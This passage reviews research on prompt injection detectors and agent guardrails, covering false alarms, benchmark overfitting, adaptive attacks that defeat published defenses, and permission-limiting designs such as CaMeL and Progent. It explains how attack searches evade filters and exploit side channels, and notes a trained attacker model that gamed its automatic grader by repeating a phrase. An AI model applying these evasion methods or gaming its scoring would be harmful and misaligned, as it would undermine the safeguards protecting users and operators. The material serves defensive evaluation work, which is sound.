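A further test mixed attacks written in the vocabulary of medicine, law, finance and programming with harmless text from each field. DistilBERT caught at least 99% of the attacks in medicine, law and finance but only 43.5% in programming. It also flagged about 25% of the harmless legal texts. That figure varied widely between training runs, but the word-frequency model, which gives the same result every time, also flagged 25%. An average over the four fields would hide both the missed attacks in programming and the false alarms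 in law.

Reformatting caused even more false alarms. DeBERTa flagged 72% of harmless prompts after Shire and Kim wrapped them in JSON, a format that many software tools use for their output. It flagged 92% when they added an official-sounding opening. The rates for ordinary text would be lower, because these prompts discussed security or instructions, and DeBERTa flagged 38% of the set they came from even without reformatting.

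Disguising the attacks hardly affected the detectors that Shire and Kim trained. DeBERTa caught 98.7% of attacks that replaced letters with digits or lookalike characters, or hid invisible characters in words. But the training data contained the same kinds of disguise, so the result doesn't show how the detector would handle a new kind.

Shire and Kim took 872 harmless prompts on subjects such as security and the design of system prompts from public collections of instructions and conversations. DeBERTa flagged 31.4% of them. The word-frequency model gave a score of 0.85 to a request for help writing a system prompt that resists hijacking. This stress test doesn't estimate how often the detectors would flag ordinary traffic, but a company that sells security software could receive many such messages.

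### Why rare attacks make false alarms so costly

In most inboxes, attacks are presumably rare. Suppose 1 message in 10,000 contains one, and a detector has 90% recall, meaning that it catches 90% of attacks, with a false-positive rate of 1%. In a million messages:

| Invented example | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless messages | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

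Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are real, or about 1 in 112. In general, if π is the share of messages that are attacks, r is recall and f is the false-positive rate,

share of alarms that are real = πr ÷ (πr + (1 − π)f).

Raising recall to 100% would barely help, since about 1 alarm in 101 would then be real. For half the alarms to be real at 90% recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or 1 in 11,000 harmless messages. Shire and Kim did the same calculation for DeBERTa and found that 7% of its alarms would be real if 1 in 1,000 messages were an attack.

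Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. A slower, more expensive check could handle 10,089 messages out of a million, but a person probably couldn't. If every alarm stops the agent, false alarms also add up over a task. An agent that reads 20 harmless texts per task, each with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, would be stopped in about 18% of its tasks.

AUC is a poor measure of how a detector performs at such low false-positive rates, because it averages recall over all false-positive rates from 0% to 100%. A detector that catches nothing until its false-positive rate reaches 1%, and everything after that, has an AUC of 0.99, but it is useless to anyone who needs a lower rate. Another detector might catch 80% of attacks with almost no false alarms, with recall then rising linearly to 100% as the false-positive rate rises to 100%. Its AUC is only 0.90,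 but it is a much better choice for a busy inbox.

Real detectors show the same kind of gap. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) tested a word-frequency model on injections mixed with harmless prompts that contain suspicious words. Its AUC was 0.92, but it caught only 23% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate and 75% at 10%. On text from familiar sources, the language model RoBERTa had an AUC of 0.98 and caught 55% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. That test had only 40 harmless prompts, so one false alarm would give a false-positive rate of 2.5%, and the 55% is the share of attacks RoBERTa caught with no false alarms.

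Small test sets generally make low rates hard to measure. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) ran fifteen released detectors on the text that tools return to agents in AgentDojo and τ-bench. The smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the 1,872 harmless outputs, but its true false-positive rate could still be about 0.16%, or some 1,600 false alarms per million harmless messages.

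### Thresholds that stop working

An operator normally sets the threshold on harmless examples so that the detector flags, say, 5% of them. That rate may not hold for other text. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested this with jailbreak detectors, which have a different target but face a similar problem. They set the threshold for one detector, MTK, on curated instructions, aiming for 5% false positives. On prompts from real users, the rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model. Setting the threshold on real prompts controlled false positives better, but it also exposed types of attack that the detectors mostly missed.

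In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three prompt injection detectors, setting each one's threshold to flag 1% of harmless standalone prompts and then keeping it fixed. At that threshold, ProtectAI's detector flagged 39.7% of harmless emails and tables. When emails and tables contained attacks that told a model to change how it answers, for example by switching languages, ProtectAI's detector missed 69% of them, and the two versions of Prompt Guard 2 missed 69% and 97%.

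A better threshold can't always fix this. ProtectAI's detector had an AUC of 0.42 on these attacks, worse than guessing, because it often gave harmless documents higher scores than malicious ones. When Biswas reset its threshold to flag 1% of the harmless documents, it missed 99% of the attacks, so it would need retraining. A general language model asked to judge the same texts had an AUC of 0.91 but still missed 80.5% of the attacks. It flagged only 0.1% of harmless documents, so a lower threshold would probably have caught more attacks.

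ProtectAI's detector does poorly partly because ordinary text around an attack lowers the score it assigns. It gave a set of harmless-sounding malicious instructions an average score of 0.52 on their own and 0.07 inside a document. The added length did not cause the drop, since the instructions scored 0.007 when surrounded by 600 characters of ordinary prose but 0.60 with the same amount of meaningless filler.

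Some operators treat a detector's score as a probability, which makes sense only if the detector is calibrated. For example, about 80% of the texts it scores at 0.8 should be attacks. The usual measure of calibration can be misleading when attacks are rare. The larger Prompt Guard 2 had an average calibration error of 0.062 on documents that included scams and misinformation, but 0.907 on the attacks alone. Only 60 of the 838 documents contained attacks, so a detector that scored every document at zero would have had an average error of only 0.072.

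These detectors gave the attacks they missed scores close to zero. This is partly true by definition, because the thresholds were between 0.004 and 0.028, but Biswas found that the missed attacks usually scored well below the thresholds. Sending only uncertain cases to a person would therefore catch few of these attacks.

Recalibration doesn't fix false positives either. Shire and Kim applied temperature scaling, a standard method that makes scores less extreme without changing their order. It halved DeBERTa's calibration error but left its false-positive rate on harmless security prompts unchanged. About a third of those prompts scored above 0.9, alongside real attacks, so any threshold high enough to let them through would also miss many attacks.

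### Three kinds of overfitting

Overfitting to known attacks can mean that a developer trains a defense on the test's own attacks or adjusts it until it passes one benchmark, or that a whole field builds and tests its defenses with the same templates. The evidence for each of the three is different.

Liu searched the training data of two detectors for text from the benchmarks used to test them. PIGuard's training data contained 1,116 complete inputs from BIPIA, a benchmark of malicious instructions hidden in emails, tables and answers about code. The table shows how PIGuard and three other detectors did on each benchmark when Liu set each detector's threshold to give 1% false positives on that benchmark.

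| Detector | Attacks caught in BIPIA | Attacks caught in AgentDojo | Attacks caught in τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

PIGuard was the best of the fifteen detectors on BIPIA and one of the worst on AgentDojo. At its default threshold, it caught many more of AgentDojo's attacks, but it also flagged 29.5% of harmless tool outputs, including a message confirming a password change. Across all the detectors, rankings on BIPIA and AgentDojo were practically unrelated, whereas image classifiers kept their ranking when researchers rebuilt ImageNet's test set.

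Memorizing the wording of attacks seems to help detectors less than one might expect. PIGuard's training data contained 53 of the 62 InjecAgent attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. When the attacks appeared inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of those in its training data and 55.8% of the rest. Horizon-Labs was trained on text that looks like an agent's input, and it did best on both agent benchmarks, although Liu found no overlap between its training data and the benchmarks. Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs whose form resembles their training data. But Liu could audit only two of the fifteen detectors, because the developers of the others don't publish enough about their training data, and the search could detect only exact copies.

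Retraining a detector can fix its errors on one benchmark without fixing them elsewhere, as Shire and Kim found when they tried to repair their own detectors. They retrained DeBERTa with 419 extra harmless prompts that sound like attacks. Its false-positive rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on 600 similar prompts written for the benchmark, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the 872 prompts from public collections. A developer with only the first set would have thought the problem solved. The experiment doesn't measure how often developers make this mistake, so that has to be inferred. In *Gate AI*, a vendor's report on its own detector, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) say that published evaluations often use a threshold tuned separately for each dataset or don't disclose it. They used one threshold for all 16 of their benchmarks.

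Researchers reuse the same material. Four studies (Fomin; Biswas; Shire and Kim; Akinrele and Gowda) use deepset's collection of injections, although each includes a warning about narrow testing. Fomin also measured one effect of similarity between datasets. When either of two collections of harmful requests was left out of training, the probe correctly classified 71.1% of the requests in the missing collection. When both were left out, it correctly classified only 44.6%, so training on one collection had helped the probe with the other. For indirect prompt injections, leaving out all three collections together made almost no difference compared with leaving out one at a time.

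That comparison can't measure how much shared templates inflate scores across the field, because all the collections are public and developers may have trained on any of them. The size of that effect can only be inferred until someone tests detectors on attacks gathered independently of the public collections and on harmless text from the systems the detectors are meant to protect.

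## What happens when published guardrails face adaptive attacks

Since 2025, several research teams have tested published defenses against adaptive attacks, and most defenses that had looked strong did badly.

### How an adaptive evaluation works

Nasr and colleagues describe most adaptive attacks as the same loop:

1. Propose one or more pieces of malicious text.
2. Run each one against the defended system and score the result.
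3. Keep the most promising ones.
4. Use them, and whatever the system revealed, to propose the next batch.

The loop ends when an attack works or the budget runs out. Gradients can guide the proposals, as in attacks on image classifiers. Reinforcement learning can train a language model to write attacks that score well, or a language model can rewrite the best attempts so far in an evolutionary search. People can also write the attacks themselves.

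A search that uses only whether the agent sent the money can't distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt. Nasr and colleagues therefore had a second language model grade each attempt in their evolutionary search from 1 to 10. But an attacker can exploit an automatic score. Against one defense, their trained attacker learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, which didn't show whether the defense worked. The researchers checked the attacks by hand to make sure that none had merely exploited the scoring.

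### Full access to two small models

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) ran an early test on agents in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. Their attacker could inspect everything, including the internals of the agent's model and of any detector, and used gradients to tune a separate attack for each of 100 InjecAgent test cases. The agents ran on two small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B.

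Zhan and colleagues tested eight defenses: three detectors, three changes to the prompt, a step that paraphrases outside text, and extra training on examples of resisted attacks. With no defense, static attacks succeeded in 56% of cases against the Vicuna agent and 9% against the Llama agent. Most defenses lowered these rates, and the extra training lowered Vicuna's the most, to 12%. When the researchers adapted the attack to each defense, it succeeded in more than 50% of cases for every combination of defense and agent. Adaptive attacks therefore succeeded against the defended Llama agent more than five times as often as static attacks had against the undefended one.

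The perplexity filter flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, such as the gibberish that gradient methods tend to produce. It caught 65% of these attacks when they weren't designed to evade it. Zhan and colleagues then adapted the attack by switching to a method that produces readable text, and the filter caught about 1%. ProtectAI's detector flagged 61% of the original attacks, but only 1% of the adapted ones for Vicuna and 10% for Llama. In most cases, the attack tuned for a defense worked better against it than attacks tuned for other defenses, so the results aren't just due to a stronger general-purpose attack.

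InjecAgent is easy to attack, though, because an attack succeeds if the agent takes just one or two actions. The tuned text mainly influenced the agent's next action. Averaged over the defenses, attacks on Llama that needed a single harmful action succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 57% for attacks that needed the agent to find private data and then send it somewhere.

Zhan and colleagues write in their summary that adaptive attacks consistently succeeded more than half the time, but that doesn't hold for their small follow-up on AgentDojo. In 16 cases, the adaptive attacks succeeded 56% of the time with no defense, 44% with a warning in the prompt and 31% with a language model as detector. They think the longer texts in AgentDojo made the attack harder to tune. The defenses may have helped a little too, but the difference between 56% and 31% is only four cases.

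### Testing with more than one instruction

A defense can also look strong because its developers tried too few attacks, static or adaptive. Jia and colleagues criticize StruQ and SecAlign (the predecessor of Meta SecAlign) for this. Both methods train a model to separate the user's instructions from the data it is processing. Their developers measured security mostly with a single injected instruction, which told the model to print a fixed phrase. They reported that gradient attacks succeeded 4% of the time against StruQ and 0% against SecAlign.

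Jia and colleagues replaced that one instruction with various language tasks and multiple-choice questions. They scored the model's performance on the attacker's task from 0 to 1. The table shows results for gradient attacks on models built from Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Defense | Language tasks: existing attack | Language tasks: adaptive attack | Exam questions: existing attack | Exam questions: adaptive attack |
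|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| StruQ | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| SecAlign | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Much of the increase in attack success came from changing the task. The success rate against SecAlign rose from a reported 0% to 72% on the exam questions before anyone adapted the attack to it, and adapting the attack added another 16 percentage points. These tests used only 50 language tasks and 25 exam questions because tuning each attack is slow. Adapting a handwritten attack didn't make it more effective against SecAlign, perhaps because the adapted version was about twice as long.

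Jia and colleagues also argue that the developers measured utility badly. The developers had compared the defended and undefended models with an older model, davinci003, and found that both beat it about equally often. When Jia and colleagues compared the defended models directly with the undefended model, StruQ's answers won 21.6% of the time and SecAlign's won 36.4%, while an equally good model would win about half the time. Accuracy on exam questions also fell from 0.45 to about 0.35 for both defended models.

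Jia and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI trained to give some sources of instructions priority over others. An ordinary handwritten attack still scored 0.68 and 0.75 on the two sets of tasks, but this result is harder to interpret. They describe each test as an instruction and its data joined into one prompt. If the model received both as a single user message, it had no difference in priority to act on, and the result is weak evidence of how it treats text from tools.

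They also tested Attention Tracker, a detector that checks whether the model's attention shifts away from the user's instruction. It caught all the handwritten attacks on the language tasks. It missed 96% of the adapted attacks, and all the adapted attacks on the exam questions.

### Twelve defenses in four families

Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organizations, carried out the broadest of these tests. They attacked twelve defenses:

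- Prompting defenses: Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching (repeating the user's request after the outside text) and RPO, which adds an optimized safety prompt.
- Trained models: Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign.
- Filters: ProtectAI's detector, Prompt Guard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
- Defenses that rely on a secret: DataSentinel and MELON.

RPO and Circuit Breakers are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. Trained attackers got past RPO in 98% of cases and Circuit Breakers in 100%. They also got past StruQ every time. DataSentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the outside text, and flags an attack if the key is missing. Its developers reported that it missed almost no attacks. The trained attacker evaded it in every case and got the target model to do the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defense.

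The other eight defenses faced an evolutionary search that could query the defended agent up to 800 times on each of 80 cases from AgentDojo's office, chat and travel suites. The table shows the ASR per test case, first for AgentDojo's standard template and then for the search. The last column shows results for Meta SecAlign, Meta's specially trained version of Llama 3.3 70B, when combined with each of the other defenses.

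| Added defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Llama 3.3 70B | Meta SecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 35% → 100% | 5% → 96% |
| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% | 28% → 99% | 1% → 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% | 25% → 100% | 4% → 99% |
| ProtectAI | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% | 31% → 94% | 6% → 94% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% | 35% → 99% | 4% → 95% |
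| PIGuard | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% | 1% → 61% | 0% → 64% |
| Model Armor | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% | 33% → 82% | 4% → 82% |
| MELON | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% | 23% → 95% | 0% → 84% |

Meta SecAlign has one of the largest gaps, from the 2% ASR its developers reported on AgentDojo to 96% under adaptive attack. Nasr and colleagues say that the ASR against Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching rose from as low as 1% to above 95%. The 1% comes from adding Spotlighting to Meta SecAlign, which had an ASR of 5% without it. On Gemini, Spotlighting lowered even the static ASR by only two points, so it offered little protection to begin with. The adaptive ASR did not exceed 95% on GPT-5 Mini, the most resistant model in the table. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but didn't test this.

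PIGuard was the most effective filter against adaptive attacks, with an ASR of at most 71%, but it reduced benign utility on Gemini from 74% to 39%. ProtectAI's detector reduced utility just as much and was much less effective against the attacks.

The attacks on MELON give some idea of how much an attacker gains from knowing a defense's design. On Llama, the search succeeded in 76% of cases without using any details of how MELON works, just by keeping whatever got through. When Nasr and colleagues added those details, the search soon found attacks that behaved differently in MELON's second run, where the user's task is hidden, and the ASR rose to 95%. Keeping the design secret would therefore have helped somewhat, but most attacks would still have worked.

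Human attackers can do better than automated search. In 29 scenarios that both the search and participants in a prize competition attacked, the search succeeded in 69%, and at least one participant succeeded in every scenario. This comparison favors the participants, because a success by any of them counted, while the search ran only once. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%, and two others who tried them all did worse than the search.

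### Why scores near zero cannot rank defenses

In the GPT-5 Mini column, every static score is 0%, with or without a defense. The adaptive scores range from 47% to 81%. Someone who saw only the static results would have no reason to choose one guardrail over another for that model, or to install one at all.

A larger static test wouldn't help much. If none of 8,000 attacks succeeded, we could be 95% confident that the true success rate was below about 0.04%, but only for attacks drawn from the same source. An adaptive attacker looks for attacks from outside that source.

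He, Wang and colleagues compared static and adaptive scores in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (June 2026). They ran five static attacks on 420 AgentDojo cases and six adaptive attacks on 40. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) per test case for agents built on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. RETA is the researchers' own defense.

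| Defense | Static, average of five attacks | Adaptive, average of six attacks | Adaptive, most successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% | 57.5% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 17.1% | 16.3% | 27.5% |
| Prompt Guard | 10.3% | 27.9% | 57.5% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 20.8% | 30.0% |
| Meta SecAlign | 3.5% | 12.5% | 25.0% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% | 50.0% |
| RETA | 2.9% | 2.9% | 7.5% |

MELON, Meta SecAlign and PIGuard have attack success rates within 0.6 percentage points of one another on static attacks, but their highest rates on adaptive attacks range from 25% to 50%. PIGuard has the best static score of any existing defense and the worst adaptive average, about the same as having no defense. The same was true on Llama-3.1-8B, the other model in the study. Static attacks succeed five times as often against prompt sandwiching as against PIGuard, but adaptive attacks succeed half as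 often. Apart from PIGuard, the defenses rank fairly similarly on static and adaptive attacks, so a static test can still separate defenses whose scores are far apart.

He and colleagues chose the 40 adaptive cases from those in which a static attack had already succeeded against the undefended model, which makes the adaptive figures look worse than they would on all 420. But this selection can't explain most of PIGuard's decline. The most successful attack on the undefended agent had a success rate only 11 points higher in the adaptive test than in the static one (57.5% against 46.2%), while for PIGuard the difference was 44 points (50.0% against 5.7%).

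The selection also shows that these adaptive attacks were fairly weak. At least one static attack had succeeded in each of the 40 cases, yet the best adaptive attack succeeded in only 57.5% of them with no defense in place. Most of the attacks were limited to 80 to 260 queries per case, and several used small models to write the text. Prompt sandwiching reduced the best attack's success rate to 27.5%, but in tests by Nasr and colleagues, attacks against it succeeded at least 95% of the time on three of the four models.

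Adaptive tests also produce conflicting rankings. PIGuard was the most resistant filter in the tests by Nasr and colleagues but the least resistant defense in this later study. The two teams may have set it up differently. It cut Gemini's benign utility almost in half in the earlier study but didn't reduce Qwen's in the later one, which suggests that it blocked far less there. An adaptive score depends on the model, threshold and attacker, so comparing defenses requires holding all three constant.

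### What training against attacks gained

If adaptive attacks defeat a model, its developer can train the next version on those attacks. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind did this for Gemini 2.5. In the attack scenario, the agent has discussed private information with the user, such as a passport number, and then reads an email or calendar entry from an attacker who wants it to send that information out. The attacker doesn't know the information or the conversation, so they have to find a single text that works across many conversations. The researchers tuned each attack on one set of invented conversations and scored it on others.

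Against an undefended Gemini 2.0, at least one of three automated attack methods succeeded in over 70% of test conversations in every scenario. Creating a highly successful attack cost less than $10. The Google team used successful attacks to produce thousands of examples, paired them with safe responses, and trained Gemini 2.5 on the pairs. The table shows the ASR per test conversation before and after this training, with each attack adapted to the model under test.

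| Attack method | Email: Gemini 2.0 | Email: Gemini 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 | Calendar: Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search over readable messages | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| One model proposes, another criticizes | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Search over random strings | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues report an average reduction of about 47%, by which they mean percentage points, as the average attack success rate fell from 89% to 42%. Much of that drop comes from the random strings, which almost stopped working. For an attacker who can choose the best of the three methods, the success rate fell 46 points in the email scenario but only 5 in the calendar scenario. Google had included the email tool in the training data and left the calendar tool out, so the protection against readable messages may not have carried over well to a new tool. Gemini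 2.5 was also more capable overall, which the researchers think made it easier to attack with ordinary language, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the training.

Shi and colleagues also ran a static test, using 1,799 prompts containing old attacks tuned for Gemini 2.0. The attack success rate fell from 92% on that model to 18% on Gemini 2.5. They say they would have overestimated the new model's robustness without the adaptive tests. They also found that the gains in the email scenario came with no noticeable loss of general ability.

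Meta SecAlign offers a cleaner comparison because Nasr and colleagues tested it alongside the Llama model it came from. The training cut the static ASR from 35% to 5%, but the adaptive ASR only from 100% to 96%. It did slow the attacker, raising the median number of queries before the first success from 14 to 37 among cases in which the search succeeded. With each of the other defenses added, the trained model also took two to six times as many queries as plain Llama.

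He et al. think part of the problem is that training examples are too similar. An automated attacker rewarded for success tends to find one approach that works and repeat it with variations. When they trained Qwen on such examples along with static attacks, the attack success rate (ASR) for one unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. Their defense, RETA, rewards the attacker for finding approaches that differ from those in earlier attacks. It also trains the agent to reason, before each action, about whether the action follows from the user's request. Against their strongest adaptive attack, an agent trained on static examples alone had an ASR of 50%. Training on varied attacks reduced it to 17.5%, and adding the reasoning and a reward for finishing the user's task reduced it to 7.5%, or 3 cases out of 40.

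RETA reduced benign utility only slightly, from 61.9% to 60.8%, but under adaptive attack it completed 55.8% of user tasks, while Meta SecAlign completed 69.2%. The researchers were testing their own defense on small models, against attacks that had limited success even against undefended agents. The study did not test RETA against the 800-query search that broke Meta SecAlign on a larger model.

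### Whether several layers do better than one

Shi and colleagues conclude that developers should combine defenses, based on results from the calendar scenario. They tested eight defenses on Gemini 2.0, and one of the most effective was a warning, placed after the outside text, that told the model not to reveal the user's private information. With this warning, the tree search attack succeeded 10.8% of the time. Against Gemini 2.5, it succeeded 94.6% of the time when training was the only defense and 6.2% when the warning was added.

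Nearly all of that protection came from the warning, which fits the test unusually well because it prohibited giving out any private information, and that was what the attacker wanted. The warning might do nothing against an attacker who wants to delete a file, and it could stop a user from sending their own passport number to a travel agent. Shi and colleagues acknowledge the second problem.

Nasr and colleagues are more skeptical about adding layers. In their table, PIGuard on top of Meta SecAlign had an adaptive ASR of 64%, much lower than Meta SecAlign alone. But PIGuard with ordinary Llama had an ASR of 61%, so Meta SecAlign added no measurable protection. MELON is the only defense in the table that clearly did better with Meta SecAlign than with ordinary Llama (84% versus 95%).

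Munirathinam (2026) tested his own detectors in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, and the results show why layered defenses can look stronger than they are. One detector recognizes reworded attacks using a method from genetics that compares sequences even after some of their parts have changed. It caught 19 of 20 static attacks, but an attacker who knew which substitutions it allows for got all 20 past it. In a related experiment, 20 attacks adapted to another detector, which looks for changes in writing style, all got past that detector, but the full set of detectors caught every one. Munirathinam presents this as partial support for combining detectors. The result supports combining them only against an attacker who knows about just one, because nobody had adapted the attacks to the full set, so they were still static attacks for the other detectors.

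### Is the attacker realistic?

A product team could reasonably object that real attackers don't get hundreds of attempts with feedback on each one, and that a company can watch for repeated failures and block the sender. The studies differ considerably in what they allow attackers to do.

| Study | What the attacker sees | Budget | What one attack has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | The internals of the model and the defense | About 30 minutes on one graphics processor per attack | Work in one test case |
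| Jia and colleagues | The internals of the model and the defense | One graphics processor for all the tests | Work in one test case |
| Shi and colleagues | The model's output, sometimes with probabilities | About 500 to 125,000 queries per attack | Work in conversations it was not tuned on |
| Nasr and colleagues (search) | The agent's output and any detector's score | Up to 800 queries per case | Work in one test case |
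| He and colleagues | The agent's actions and whether the attack worked | Mostly 80 to 260 queries per case | Work in one test case |

Nasr and colleagues answer that they are asking whether a defense works, not how much trouble it causes an attacker. Security researchers have long assumed that the attacker knows the system's design and has plenty of computing power, because a defense that relies on the attacker lacking either one can fail once the attacker gets it. They rely on limits to the attacker's computing power only when breaking the defense would take more than anyone has.

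Their own results show that the budgets hardly mattered and that attackers don't need large-scale computing. The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. The median successful attack on Gemini took 13 queries with no defense, 14 with Spotlighting, and 46 with PIGuard.

Limiting the number of attempts would help only if the attacker had to practice on the victim. Someone attacking a widely sold assistant can practice on their own account, using an inbox filled with invented messages. The Google study comes closest to this because its attacks had to work in conversations the attacker had never seen. The attacker did know what the user would ask and what kind of information to look for, and the agent always read the malicious text. But the attacker may not even need a copy of the defense. In 8 of 24 combinations of attack and defense, attacks tuned on the undefended Gemini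 2.0 worked better against the defended version than attacks tuned on that version. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defenses make the search for attacks harder without removing the weakness, as the obscured gradients did in image recognition.

The objection is stronger when the attacker can't get a close copy. Changing the model from Gemini 2.0 to Gemini 2.5 cut the old attacks' success rate from 92% to 18%. A company that runs a private agent with unusual tools and changes its model often may be considerably safer than the adaptive scores suggest. The Google researchers tested the model without the public product's additional protections and deliberately left out rate limits and monitoring, so their results don't show how much these would help.

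These studies also don't count real attackers. They provide strong evidence that a capable person with access to a similar system could get past most of these guardrails, but hardly any evidence about how many people will try. Nasr and colleagues still recommend keeping detectors as a limited layer, since they can block unsophisticated attacks. A filter may be worth having just to stop careless attackers, provided that it doesn't halve the agent's utility.

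The results don't cover CaMeL and other defenses that plan the agent's actions before it reads any outside text. Nasr and colleagues left them out because the attack would be certain to fail in most of their scenarios. In another study, He and colleagues left them out for lack of tasks that would fairly test both their security and their usefulness. Five of Nasr's coauthors also helped develop CaMeL, and even they acknowledge that it makes agents less useful.

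## Defenses that restrict what an agent can do

Most of the guardrails that adaptive attacks have broken rely on a model to recognize or ignore malicious text. Some newer defenses assume that the model will sometimes be fooled, and use ordinary software to limit what it can do next. For example, a program might block every payment to an unfamiliar account. New or more persuasive wording gets attacks past many detectors, but it doesn't change what this rule blocks, so a good benchmark score for this kind of defense seems more likely to hold up in real use.

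*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites the precedent of SQL injection, in which attackers type database commands into a web form. Developers solved that problem by setting the structure of each query before inserting what the visitor typed, rather than by getting better at spotting malicious input. The database then couldn't read the visitor's text as a command. Natural language has no grammar that separates commands from data, so developers have to enforce the separation outside the model.

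### CaMeL fixes the plan first

Take AgentDojo's task of paying a bill saved as a text file. CaMeL would handle it roughly like this:

1. A language model that sees only the user's request writes a short program in a restricted version of Python. The program reads the file, finds the account number and the amount, and sends the money.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
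3. When the program needs a detail from the bill, a second model extracts it. This model has no tools, so a malicious bill can only make it return a wrong value.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against written policies. One policy might be that money can go only to accounts the user has named. If a call breaks a policy, the interpreter blocks it or asks the user.

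Hidden text in the bill can't add a second transfer, because the program contains only one, but it can change the account number in that transfer. The policy would catch the change, but a genuine bill's account number also comes from the file, so the user has to approve the transfer in either case. People who get many approval requests stop reading them. Narisetty and colleagues call such tasks, in which outside text has to determine an important action, the deepest open problem for this kind of defense.

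If CaMeL's interpreter works and its policies are right, an attacker can't make the agent take a step that isn't in the program or openly send data where the policies forbid it. This guarantee doesn't cover harmful text, such as a misleading summary of a poisoned document. CaMeL's developers also demonstrated two side channels, which leak information indirectly. In one, a program opens a public web page once for every unpaid bill, so whoever runs the page can learn the number of bills by counting the visits. The other uses errors that the attacker triggers. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) traces part of the difficulty to Python, whose handling of errors makes it hard to prove where information can flow. CaMeL's data labels can also be wrong from the start, for example if a user pastes a stranger's text into the request.

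The loss of utility depends heavily on the model and the tasks. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with OpenAI's o3, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. With GPT-4o, CaMeL's published benign utility is only 54%. *DRIFT* (2025), which presents a rival defense, tested CaMeL on the six AgentDojo tasks that can't be planned in advance and found that CaMeL completed none. Failing all six lowers the overall score by only about six points, which helps hide the weakness that reduced CaMeL's utility to zero on AgentDyn.

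### Progent limits permissions

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) leaves the agent unchanged and puts a checkpoint between it and its tools. The checkpoint enforces a policy, which is a list of rules that each allow or forbid calls to one tool depending on the call's arguments. Rules that forbid take priority, and the checkpoint blocks any call that no rule allows.

In their example, a user asks the agent to complete a to-do list that Alice emailed. A language model writes the first policy from the request alone, allowing only a search for that email. The task on the list is to post a summary of recent emails to the user's Slack account. The model then proposes an update that allows reading email and posting to Slack, and another that limits posts to that account. One email contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows sending email, so the checkpoint blocks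 the call.

The model that updates the policy also reads the malicious email, so the attacker may persuade it to add the missing permission. To prevent this, a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares each proposed policy P′ with the current policy P. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that P allows, an update takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that P′ allows nothing new. Any other update needs approval, from a person or under a setting chosen in advance. Between approvals, the agent's permissions can only shrink, whatever the attacker persuades the model to propose.

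On AgentDojo, Progent reduced GPT-4o's ASR per test case from 39.9% to 1.0% while largely preserving utility. However, the approver in that test accepted every policy expansion, to imitate a careless user. This removed the guarantee, so the 1.0% mainly reflects how well GPT-4o writes policies. The ASR was 2.5% when the first policy was left unchanged and 0% when a careful person reviewed the policies. Only 6% of updates needed approval, though that share could be higher on tasks that need more replanning.

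Progent doesn't cover harmful text or harmful actions that the task's permissions allow. For example, a seller might trick an agent into preferring its product over equally valid options. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this limit and removed two such attacks, which steer the agent to a different hotel, from their AgentDojo tests, so the 1.0% leaves out cases the defense can't handle. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that the guarantee depends on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when they write them.

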